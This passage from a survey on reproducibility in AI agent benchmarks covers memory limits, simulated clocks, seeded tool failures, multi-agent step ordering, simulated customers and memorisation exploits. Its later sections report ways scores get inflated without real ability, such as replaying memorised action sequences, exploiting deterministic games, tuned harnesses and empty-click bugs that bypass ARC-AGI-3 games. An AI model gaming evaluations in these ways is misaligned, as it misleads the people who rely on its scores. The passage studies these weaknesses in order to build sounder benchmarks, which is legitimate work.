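Up to 3×, extra resources mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Above 3×, they made some tasks easier. Between 3× and no limit, the error rate fell by 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Avoided crashes could explain less than half of this gain, even if every one had become a success. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests.

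One task requires fitting a Bayesian network. Some AI models start by installing many Python packages. Under a strict memory limit, this uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. The memory limit therefore affects which model looks better.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but didn't test other companies' models rigorously. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when its servers were busy, but they didn't measure this.

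Mistakes in the tasks can change scores even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking. Every agent faces the same defective tasks, whereas a difference in memory may help only the agents that one laboratory tests.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the reserved memory and the kill limit separately for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two values differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Anthropic also advises running public coding benchmarks on several days and at different times, and being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented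 and match.

The condition that scores differ "only by noise" is weak because fewer runs make it easier to meet. A p-value of 0.40 means that Anthropic didn't detect a difference between 1× and 3×, not that there was none. Across the moderate settings, scores varied by almost 2 points. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable difference in advance, say one point, and require enough runs to rule out anything larger.

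Evaluators also need a rule for counting crashes. If an agent passes 50 of 100 attempts and six of the other 50 crash, leaving out the crashes raises its score from 50% to 53%. The higher score would overstate the agent's ability if, as in Anthropic's experiment, most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with plenty of resources, then choosing limits that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks, and it used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The developers treat any later change to the agent's resources as a reason to rerun the agents.

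Such a long limit keeps server speed from affecting most scores. It also means an agent that takes seven hours gets the same credit as one that takes ten minutes.

### Events on a simulated clock

Some benchmarks include time pressure on purpose. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. In one scenario, the agent asks the user's colleagues who is supposed to order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The grader checks that the agent acts within a window around the correct time.

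Gaia2 runs on Meta's Agents Research Environments, a platform introduced in *ARE* (2025). The platform queues events by simulated time. A scenario's designer can schedule an event at a fixed time, such as a message one minute after the start, or relative to another event. Events can also depend on conditions, so a cab company can cancel a ride only if the agent has booked one.

The simulated clock runs while the model generates its response. If an email arrives in the meantime, the harness can add a notification to the agent's context before the next step. If the agent calls a wait tool, the simulation jumps from one event to the next, so a scenario that spans hours can finish in minutes.

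*ARE* defines its environment as an MDP that is deterministic given a fixed starting state and seed. The state includes the apps, the clock and the notification system. But the clock also advances while the model thinks, so two runs with identical actions can differ if a faster model acts before an email arrives and a slower one acts after it. The platform logs the time of every event, so an auditor has the information needed to repeat each action at its original simulated time.

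Froger and colleagues measured the effect of thinking time by rerunning the time-sensitive scenarios in an "instant" mode, in which generating a response takes no simulated time. The score of GPT-5 with high reasoning effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4% and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 8.1% to 26.7%, which reversed their ranking.

More reasoning helped GPT-5 on tasks that require a long series of actions but not on those with deadlines:

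| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Long series of actions | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The decline in the last column is less certain than the effect of the instant mode. It is a fall from about eight successes per run to none, out of 160 time-sensitive scenarios. The agent harness also contributed to the low scores. It makes one tool call at a time, but some scenarios require several actions within a narrow window.

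A rate limit or outage at the model's provider could make an agent miss a deadline. Gaia2's harness therefore pauses the simulated clock during each response, then moves it forward to account for the generation time. If the harness uses the measured time, a busy server can still change the result. A harness could instead add a fixed amount of simulated time for each token, so the same text always takes the same time. But the score would then depend on the evaluator's assumption about the model's speed rather than the speed users experience.

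### Frozen, simulated and real time

Benchmarks can handle time in three main ways:

| Clock | While the model thinks | When the same actions give the same result | Can it test deadlines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing changes | If the environment is deterministic | No |
| Simulated | Scheduled events happen | If the environment is deterministic and each action has the same simulated time | Yes |
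| Real | Anything can happen | Never guaranteed | Yes |

TAU-bench and SWE-bench pause the environment while the agent works. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. The benchmark moves its clock forward only when the agent acts, and it reports new purchases every simulated morning. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) schedules changes by position in a series of tasks, so every agent meets a given change at the same task, however long it has taken. This method tests whether agents adapt to changes, but not whether they act in time.

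*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists a "time-invariance trade-off" among the main engineering problems of environments that keep state. A benchmark is time-invariant if the same actions have the same result whenever someone runs it. This usually requires fixing the date and excluding outside changes, so the environment gradually becomes less like the services people use.

A fixed date can also cause errors if some tools don't use it. One Gaia2 task asks for a yoga session every evening from 16 to 21 October 2024. If one tool used the simulated date and another the computer's real date, an agent could look for conflicts in the wrong year. Every part of the environment therefore needs to use the same clock, as in CFAgentBench. Agents Research Environments gives agents a tool for checking the simulated time.

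Timing is especially important for robots, because an action based on an old camera image may no longer be safe. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmarks add sensor delays, vary the model's response time, and report how often the robot missed a deadline or acted on outdated information. If the delays come from a saved list, the benchmark can test every model with the same ones.

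### Random failures that repeat

A checklist for agent benchmarks from the UIUC Kang Lab requires tools to stay available throughout an evaluation. If a tool becomes unavailable, the evaluation must stop or handle the error properly. This rule concerns accidental failures, but a designer may also want to include failures on purpose to test whether agents can recover.

Gaia2 adds noise to 160 of its scenarios by making tools fail at random, changing how agents must call them, and sending irrelevant messages. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort solved 35.4% of these scenarios and an average of 48.2% across the five groups without added noise. The comparison is rough because the noisy scenarios are based on only a fifth of the originals.

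Such failures are repeatable if the harness draws them from a seeded schedule. If calls fail independently, the harness can compute whether each one fails from the seed and a description of the call, as described in the section on fixed seeds. For outages, it can draw a list of periods before the run starts, so that their times don't depend on what the agent does. For example, the payment service might be down from second 30 to 52 and again from second 131 to 140.

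Independent failures and outages can favour different agents. Suppose the shop no longer ships orders during the run, and its payment service works for 80 seconds at a time on average, then goes down for 20. The chance that it changes in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has been up or down. A first call still fails 20% of the time. After a failure, a retry d seconds later fails with probability

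0.2 + 0.8 · e^(−d/16).

With a delay of 5 seconds, the retry fails 79% of the time, so agent B's value is 0.84. With a delay of 60 seconds, the retry fails 22% of the time and B's value is 0.96. The slow model now does better because the service has had more time to recover.

Outages also require a clock that moves. If the clock is frozen, a 20-second outage never ends and every retry fails. The designer then has to measure the outage in calls rather than seconds, or advance the clock by a fixed amount after each action.

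A harness can enforce rate limits without random numbers. If the shop accepts at most three calls in any ten seconds, the harness can use the times of previous calls to decide whether to refuse a new one. Those times are therefore part of the environment's state.

A rate limit on a real clock can make an action replay fail, because the replay leaves out the agent's thinking time. Four calls that were originally a minute apart may arrive within a second, and the shop refuses the fourth. If the clock is simulated, the harness can advance it to each call's original time before making the call.

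*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) lists the "disturbance streams" and the distribution of starting states among the things needed to reproduce its experiments. Saving the schedule of planned failures is safer than saving only its seed, because a later software version might generate different failures from the same seed. The log should also mark every planned failure, or an evaluator might mistake one for a crash and give the agent another attempt.

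## Several agents and simulated users

Other parties, such as a second agent or a customer who answers the agent's questions, can also change the environment. The agent's score then depends on how they behave, and repeating a run means repeating their behaviour too.

### Games with several players

A stochastic game extends the MDP to several players. With two players, it has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a starting distribution, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) that depend on both players' actions. Each player has its own reward, so the players can be opponents, partners or something in between. In *NetForge RL*, the attacker and defenders play a stochastic game in which each sees only part of the network.

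A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, describes players who share one reward but get separate observations. For example, a support agent and a customer may both want to fix the customer's phone, but the agent sees only the account and the customer sees only the phone.

Suppose the refund shop adds a second agent that manages the warehouse, and both agents act at the same time in each step. If the warehouse agent ships the order, nobody can refund it any more. If the warehouse agent waits, a refund call fails 20% of the time, as before.

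### One agent's view of the others

Most benchmarks score one agent and treat everyone else as part of the environment. Let π₂(a₂ | s) be the probability that the second agent takes action a₂ in state s. Both agents choose at the same time, so once we know the state, the first agent's choice gives no further information about the second's. We can therefore average over the second agent's actions:

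P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over all a₂.

If the warehouse agent ships a waiting order with probability 0.1 per step, a refund call succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Agent A, which calls once, has a value of 0.72, and agent B, which retries once, has a value of 0.85. If the warehouse agent ships with probability 0.5, the values fall to 0.40 and 0.44, although neither the refund agents nor the shop's code has changed.

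The same averaging works for a conversation, with the other party's reply in place of a₂. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict text environments, likewise treats a user's reply as one possible result of an action, alongside a web page or terminal output.

P₁ defines an MDP if the second agent's policy stays the same within and between runs and the state includes whatever that agent remembers and uses. For example, if the warehouse agent always ships on its third step, the state must include its step count. If the first agent cannot see this count, it faces a POMDP. Repeating a run exactly also requires controlling the second agent's random choices.

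| Second player | Fixed policy | Memory in the state | Random choices controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded script | Yes | Yes, if the snapshot includes its variables | Yes |
| Agent that keeps learning | No | Only if the snapshot includes what it has learned | Possibly |
| Hosted language model | Until the provider changes it | Usually, as the conversation | No |
| Person | No | No | No |

An evaluator can freeze a learning agent by switching off its learning and loading the same weights before each run. A hosted model is harder to control because its replies can vary even at temperature 0, as coding agents' outputs did in experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues. A person can't repeat a task under the same conditions because they remember earlier attempts.

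### Simulated customers

The second player in an agent benchmark is most often a language model that simulates a customer. TAU-bench (τ-bench) gives this model instructions with the customer's goals and constraints. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's policy, and use its tools to change a database. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A run passes if the final database matches the expected one and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires.

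TAU-bench's customers can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has 30 tools for checking and changing a simulated phone. If the customer's mobile data doesn't work, the agent may have to enable roaming on the account and persuade the customer to turn off airplane mode.

Barres and colleagues model this as a Dec-POMDP whose state consists of the agent's database, the customer's database and the history of the run. Their transition function is deterministic. A language model can still play the customer, because the customer's messages count as actions, so any randomness in them belongs to the customer's policy. If an evaluator instead treats the customer as part of the environment, the transitions become random.

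Having to work through a customer made the telecom tasks much harder. When the agent controlled all the tools itself, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher and o4-mini's was 25 points higher.

The simulated customer causes some failures. Annotators found customer errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail conversations and 16% of telecom conversations. Many were harmless, but errors made the task impossible in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations. Even a perfect agent would therefore probably fail about one airline conversation in eight. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone tools, which leave the customer less to make up. But the domains have different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

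### How the choice of simulator changes the score

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on TAU-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average success rate over three runs was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open language model, found larger differences on τ²-bench. The table shows success rates in percent on the retail tasks, with four attempts per task.

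| Simulated customer | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Nemotron-3-Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.6 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.6 | 80.7 | 75.7 | 86.4 |

GLM-4.5-Air gained 23.7 points when Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4 as the simulated customer. It trailed INTELLECT-3 by 11.4 points with Sonnet 4 and led by 5 points with Sonnet 5, a reversal too large to be likely by chance. The telecom ranking stayed the same with all three customers. In the airline tasks, Rufus-Air took first place from Nemotron-3-Super when Sonnet 4.5 was the customer, but by only 0.5 points, or one attempt in 200.

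Published τ²-bench scores are therefore hard to compare. According to *Rufus-Air*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis uses a Qwen3 model as the simulated customer, while two developers don't say in their technical reports which model they used.

A simulated customer can also make a task easier without the score showing it. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent with seven different customers on 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, though some of this range is due to chance because there was only one run per task. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the customer had broken its instructions, according to a language model that graded the conversations.

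The simulated customers most often broke their instructions by giving information before the agent asked for it. One customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. This had little effect on the success rate, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. Two laboratories could therefore report the same score even though one agent had to collect the information and the other received it unprompted. In telecom, the agent scored 94.7% with either Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in only 47% of runs and GPT-4.1-mini in only 74%.

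### Running the same simulator again

Scores also vary when the customer model stays the same. On *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark in the style of τ²-bench, the standard deviation over three runs ranged from 0.5 to 9.2 points, depending on the agent and the domain. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), another benchmark with simulated users, reports at most 2 points over three runs for two GPT-6 models. Standard deviations from three runs are rough estimates, but the difference suggests that evaluators should measure the variation on their own benchmark. *VitaBench* (2025) did this with 32 runs, resampled them to see how precise fewer runs would be, and settled on four.

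These figures combine the randomness of the agent and the customer. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, separates out part of it by having its simulated user give feedback only after the agent's first attempt fails, so the user can't affect first attempts. When the researchers ran the same coding model twice at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail on the first attempt. Without this control, an evaluator comparing two simulated users could mistake such changes for an effect of the users.

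A simulated user with a fixed seed may still reply differently between runs if its temperature is above zero. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), for example, uses seed 42 for the agent, the user and the branching of runs, but sets the user's temperature to 0.7, as in the original TAU-bench.

### Simulated and real users

A simulated customer may behave unlike a real one even if its behavior is perfectly repeatable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 TAU-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, at a rate of up to 77.8%.

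The simulated customers were more polite than people and gave more information at once. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. People also complained more when something went wrong, whereas simulators tended to suggest another approach. The human participants were paid to play a role, so real customers with their own money at stake may differ from the simulators in other ways.

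Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates measured with simulated customers can be too high or too low. They chose 18 retail tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent had solved them in five runs with a simulated customer, then had people attempt them with the same agent. The agent succeeded with 39% of US participants on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, and with 31% on tasks it had never solved in simulation. Part of the second difference may come from how the tasks were selected, because a task with no successes in five runs can still have a success rate well above zero.

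The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated results were also further from the real ones for AAVE speakers, so no single correction would make simulated scores accurate for both groups.

Making a simulated user sound more human doesn't necessarily make the simulated success rate more accurate. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared simulators with 483 human conversations in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer with no added personality, the simulated success rate was off by 21 points. A method called PPol, which writes realistic personas, made the customer harder to distinguish from a person but increased the error to 34 points. Their own method reduced the error to 12 points. The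 study used only one agent, so it doesn't show which simulator would rank several agents correctly.

Checking a simulator against recordings of real users has the same limitation as scoring an agent against a recording. A recorded conversation doesn't contain the right reply to a new agent that says or builds something different, as *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out. The simulator has to keep the original user's goals but respond to the new agent's work.

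To test existing methods for evaluating simulators, they introduced ten faults, such as telling the simulated user to approve broken work. None of four earlier sets of measures detected more than six faults, and all four missed a simulated user that favoured one agent, which can directly change a leaderboard. Their own measures detected all ten, but they had designed these after seeing what the earlier ones missed. When they applied their measures to six simulators, the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the original users.

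### The order of actions

If two agents can act at any time, the result may depend on which acts first. If two shopping agents take five steps each, their steps can interleave in 252 ways, the number of ways to choose which five of the ten positions belong to the first agent.

Suppose the shop has one item left. The first agent tries to buy it on its second step and the second agent on its fourth. The first agent gets the item in 226 of the 252 possible step orders, and the second agent gets it in the other 26. Seeding the models and the shop doesn't determine which order occurs, because the order depends on how quickly the models respond and when the operating system runs each program. The orders are not equally likely, since a fast agent may finish all its steps before a slow one starts.

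Changing the order of two agents' steps usually doesn't affect the final state, for example when both only read the catalogue or when they buy different items. But if the agents share a random number generator, even these swaps can change which number each agent gets, unless the harness computes each number from a description of the event.

The simplest way to fix the order is to make the agents take turns, as τ²-bench does with the agent and the customer. This suits a conversation, but it removes the conflicts that arise when agents work at the same time. If the shopping agents alternate, whichever goes first always gets the item.

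Alternatively, the harness can record the order of events and reproduce it. SymTrace, the replay tool by Luan and colleagues, records which events depend on which others. These dependencies don't determine the order of independent events, so it saves that order too. During replay, it uses this record only to check the agents' requests and leaves the scheduling to the original software. A harness that enforced the order would have to hold back any action that arrived early. In either case, the record fits only the original run. If the original agent took five steps and a new one takes seven, the record has no place for the last two.

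A seeded scheduler also works for new agents. Whenever more than one agent could act, the harness uses its own seeded random number generator to choose which goes next. The same seed and actions then give the same order, and running the benchmark with many seeds shows how much the order matters.

Both the seed and the scheduling rule affect the result. If the scheduler flips a fair coin before each step, the first agent gets the last item 81% of the time. If it instead picks one of the 252 complete orders at random, the first agent gets the item 90% of the time. A benchmark therefore has to publish its scheduling rule. Fixed tie-breaking rules can also favour one side. In *NetForge RL*, for example, the defender wins if its action and the attacker's take effect at the same moment.

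### Real repairs and lucky reruns

The order of the agents' actions and the models' outputs can change between runs, which makes it hard to tell whether a developer has fixed a multi-agent system. If the developer edits a prompt and the next run passes, the edit may have corrected the fault, or the agents may have taken a different path.

Luan and colleagues tested this on their 536 failed web-task runs from three multi-agent systems. Some methods reran the whole task up to three times. Others replayed the run to a chosen step, intervened once and let it continue live.

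| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun without guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with advice from a critic | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a random step and intervene | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a suspicious step and give targeted advice | 1 | 20.15% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than rerunning the task without guidance, so a success after either one is weak evidence that the feedback fixed anything. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

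Some passes were not real repairs. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The system never found the weather records, but in one rerun it relied on general knowledge and answered "30%", which the grader marked correct.

The targeted method repaired far more failures than intervening at a random step did, so replay alone doesn't explain its success. The method both chose a better step and gave specific advice, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. All the systems used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

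*Repairs for Whom?* (2026) found that the repair that looks best when tested with another model may not be the best one for the deployed agent. The study therefore evaluates repairs on new runs of the deployed agent, separate from the runs used to select them.

### Averaging over a pool of partners

If exact replay is impossible, an evaluator can test every agent with the same pool of partners and average the results. In Jain and Sandhu's study, the GPT-5.5 agent averaged 74.0% over all seven customers. This figure depends less on any one customer than a score from a single simulator would.

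As with tasks, more runs don't remove the uncertainty from the choice of partners. If V is the variance of an agent's true score across possible partners, a random sample of K partners adds V / K to the variance of the average. The seven customers' scores had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so if the customers were a random sample, the average would have a standard error of about 2 points. But evaluators choose popular or cheap models, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

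The average can also hide differences between partners. In the retail results from *Rufus-Air*, INTELLECT-3 averaged 72.6% over the three customers and GLM-4.5-Air averaged 70.8%, but GLM-4.5-Air scored higher with two of the three. Evaluators should therefore publish the score for each partner as well as the average.

The models in a fixed pool have to remain available. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models from the original TAU-bench paper, but its provider had retired it in October 2025. Models with downloadable weights are safer because a laboratory can store them with their prompts and settings.

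Adding more user simulators doesn't make a benchmark realistic if every one of them is too polite and helpful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and a range of difficulty. The evaluator can then report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators.

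## Whether a deterministic benchmark measures the right ability

If an environment always responds the same way, an agent can succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of actions without looking at the results. A benchmark can therefore be repeatable and still give a high score to an agent that would fail if anything changed. Researchers testing learning programs on Atari games encountered this problem in the 2010s.

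### The Brute and sticky actions

The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. The console had no source of randomness, so in almost every game the same actions always lead to the same outcome. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested the Brute, an algorithm that exploits this. The Brute records the score of every sequence of actions it tries, and it needs to try each one only once because the result never changes. It then follows the best sequence so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one.

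In an earlier report, from 2015, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues compared it with DQN, a neural network that learns to choose actions from the screen image. They then introduced "sticky actions". At every time step, there is a 0.25 probability that the environment repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
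|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute outscored DQN in the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, but DQN outscored the Brute in both games when sticky actions were added. In Asterix, sticky actions reduced the Brute's score by 96% and DQN's by 11%. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) made sticky actions the default in *Dopamine*, a software package for reinforcement learning experiments. They found that sticky actions usually lowered scores but that Rainbow, a newer learning method, still beat DQN.

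With sticky actions, a change of action takes effect immediately with probability 0.75. A memorised sequence with 20 changes therefore runs exactly as planned in 0.3% of games. An agent that watches the screen can see when an action has continued too long and correct for it. The environment is still an MDP, but its state now includes the previous action, so a snapshot has to save that too.

Random starting states are a weaker remedy than sticky actions. Some researchers let each game run for a random number of steps before the agent took control, or started it from a random point in a human player's game. The rest of the game is as deterministic as before. If there are 30 possible starts, the Brute has to memorise 30 sequences instead of one. Sticky actions at least double the number of possible paths with every change of action, so 20 changes produce more than a million. In Freeway, waiting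 at the start has no effect, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well with random starts.

The refund shop has the same weakness. Suppose a benchmark has 100 refund tasks with different random numbers, all generated from one published seed. Agent E has memorised how many refund calls each task needs and makes that many without reading the replies. On the published seed, E scores 100%, while agent B, which reads the replies and retries once, has an expected score of 96%. On a new seed, E's expected score drops to 83% and B's stays at 96%. Changing the customers' names and orders but keeping the same random numbers would not lower E's score.

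### Memorised tasks and language-model agents

The Brute plays the same game thousands of times, while a language-model agent usually starts each task with no memory of earlier attempts. But the model's training data may include the tasks or their solutions, and developers can tune an agent harness to tasks they have seen.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games meant to test whether an agent can discover both the rules and the goal. But *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' actions. The foundation therefore leaves scores on these games off its official leaderboard. It keeps another 110 games private, half for testing models through their providers' servers and half for a competition.

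The foundation also found signs that models had trained on its two earlier benchmarks, which consist of coloured grids encoded as numbers. Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called the number 3 green, although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or which numbers stood for which colours. This suggests that the model had learned the format, but not that it had memorised the answers.

In another of the foundation's examples, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one, but 0% on a second game either way. The foundation concludes that success with a tuned harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. However, the harness builders had targeted three other games, so the 97.1% may be a success on an unfamiliar game. The example is better evidence that the benefit of a harness varies greatly between games.

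An agent can also exploit determinism within a single run. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that uses no language model. It keeps a map of every screen it has seen and every action it has tried there, then takes the shortest route to an untried action. This worked because the games in the ARC-AGI-3 preview were deterministic. The program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it solved 10 levels of the three private games, compared with 5 for the best language-model agent and 6 for random play. Rudakov and colleagues acknowledge that their method "would fail under stochasticity".

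The full version of ARC-AGI-3 discourages such searches without adding randomness. It scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person needs by the number the agent takes, then squaring the result, so an agent that takes 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%. This penalises trial and error during the test, but an agent that has already memorised a short solution still gets full marks.

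*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) reports that simple action scripts can finish all 25 public games, 10 of them with one blind action. Software faults may explain many of these results. Clicks with empty coordinates bypassed 18 games, and in one game a logged error came just before every win. The foundation's own tests required that up to a million random actions fail to beat any level after the first.

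By mid-2026, language models could complete the public games without such tricks. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) found that an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The model was released after the games, so Rodionov treats this result only as evidence that the public set has become too easy.

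Results on the private games are more informative, because memorising the public games can't explain high scores on them. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports 99.9% for the same model with OpenAI's harness. In December, the winning entry in the separate competition scored 72.56%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Training on many similar games might still have raised the scores, and the 37-point gap between the harnesses shows that a score depends on the whole agent, including its harness.

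Agents can also do worse when only the surface of a task changes. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how agents learn from repeated play, found that new layouts or characters can slow their learning even if the rules stay the same. Agents were also more likely than people to reuse strategies that had worked before. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026), agents answered questions about environments in which they had carried out tasks. Their success on the tasks did not reliably indicate how well they understood the environment.

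### The argument for deterministic environments

In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that agents need deterministic environments to complete long tasks. Many websites shuffle their search results, personalise prices and vary in speed. People can cope with this variation, but it gives an agent another chance to fail at every step. Ding and Wang want online services to offer agents a separate interface with stable results, honest rankings, facts the agent can check and a guaranteed response time.

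They use δ for the probability that the environment responds correctly at one step. The probability of completing a task with k steps is then

P(success) ≤ δᵏ.

Their example is a purchasing agent that finds suppliers, compares them, asks about custom options, negotiates, pays and checks the delivery. If each step's chance of success, δ, is 0.9, all six steps succeed 53% of the time. If δ is 0.8, that falls to 26%. The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks. If the environment responds correctly 90% of the time at each step of a ten-step task, a perfect agent that never retries has an expected score of only 35%.

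But Ding and Wang make clear that δ measures correctness, not repeatability. An environment that always returns the same wrong answer is perfectly repeatable but has a δ of 0. Fixing the refund shop's seed makes it repeatable but no more reliable, so the bound is a reason to build dependable services, not to fix a benchmark's seed.

The bound also assumes that steps fail independently. Suppose a service works throughout 90% of sessions and is down throughout the rest. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9, and so does the whole six-step task, even though the bound is 53%. Ding and Wang accept that the success rate can exceed the bound if failures cluster in this way, but maintain that it still falls exponentially with the number of steps unless some sessions are perfectly reliable.

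That claim is wrong. Suppose the probability of success per step is fixed within a session but varies across sessions, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of a perfectly reliable session is then zero, but all k steps succeed with probability 1/(k + 1), which falls much more slowly than exponentially. For ten steps this probability is about 9%, but the bound gives 0.1% with an average δ of 0.5.

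Retries weaken the bound further. If the agent can make r attempts at each step, the probability of success becomes

[1 − (1 − δ)ʳ]ᵏ.

With δ = 0.9 and two attempts per step, the purchasing agent succeeds 94% of the time instead of 53%. Ding and Wang reply that cost, delays and rate limits restrict retries, and that a fixed number of retries leaves fewer per step as tasks get longer. But an agent can save its retries for the steps that fail. In a ten-step task with δ = 0.9, three spare attempts in total raise the success rate from 35% to 97%. This calculation assumes that the agent notices every failure and that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt.

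Ding and Wang also claim that improving the environment has exponential returns, while improving the model has at best linear ones. But if each response is correct with probability δ, and the agent handles a correct response properly with probability a, then k independent steps succeed with probability (aδ)ᵏ. Increasing a by 5% therefore helps as much as increasing δ by 5%.

Ding and Wang propose an experiment on TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark, but report no results. A seeded program would replace some tool responses with plausible errors, such as a price that is 5% too high. For six-step tasks, they predict 100% success with no errors, 53% when 10% of calls return errors, and 12% when 30% do. These predictions need a correction for the agent's own mistakes, because agents on TAU-bench don't score 100% even when every tool works. Ding and Wang say they would retract their position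 if agents completed more than 90% of tasks with eight or more steps on services like today's business interfaces.

### Testing agents with services that fail

Deployed agents use services that sometimes fail, so a benchmark in which every tool works can overstate their reliability. If refund calls never failed in the shop, agents A and B would both score 100%, and the scores would not show that only B can recover from an error.

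Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, recorded agents' tool calls and then reran the agents with one of 12 kinds of fault inserted into a tool response, such as a timeout or a week-old value. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, meaning that the agents confidently used wrong tool outputs and had no reason to retry because they didn't notice the error.

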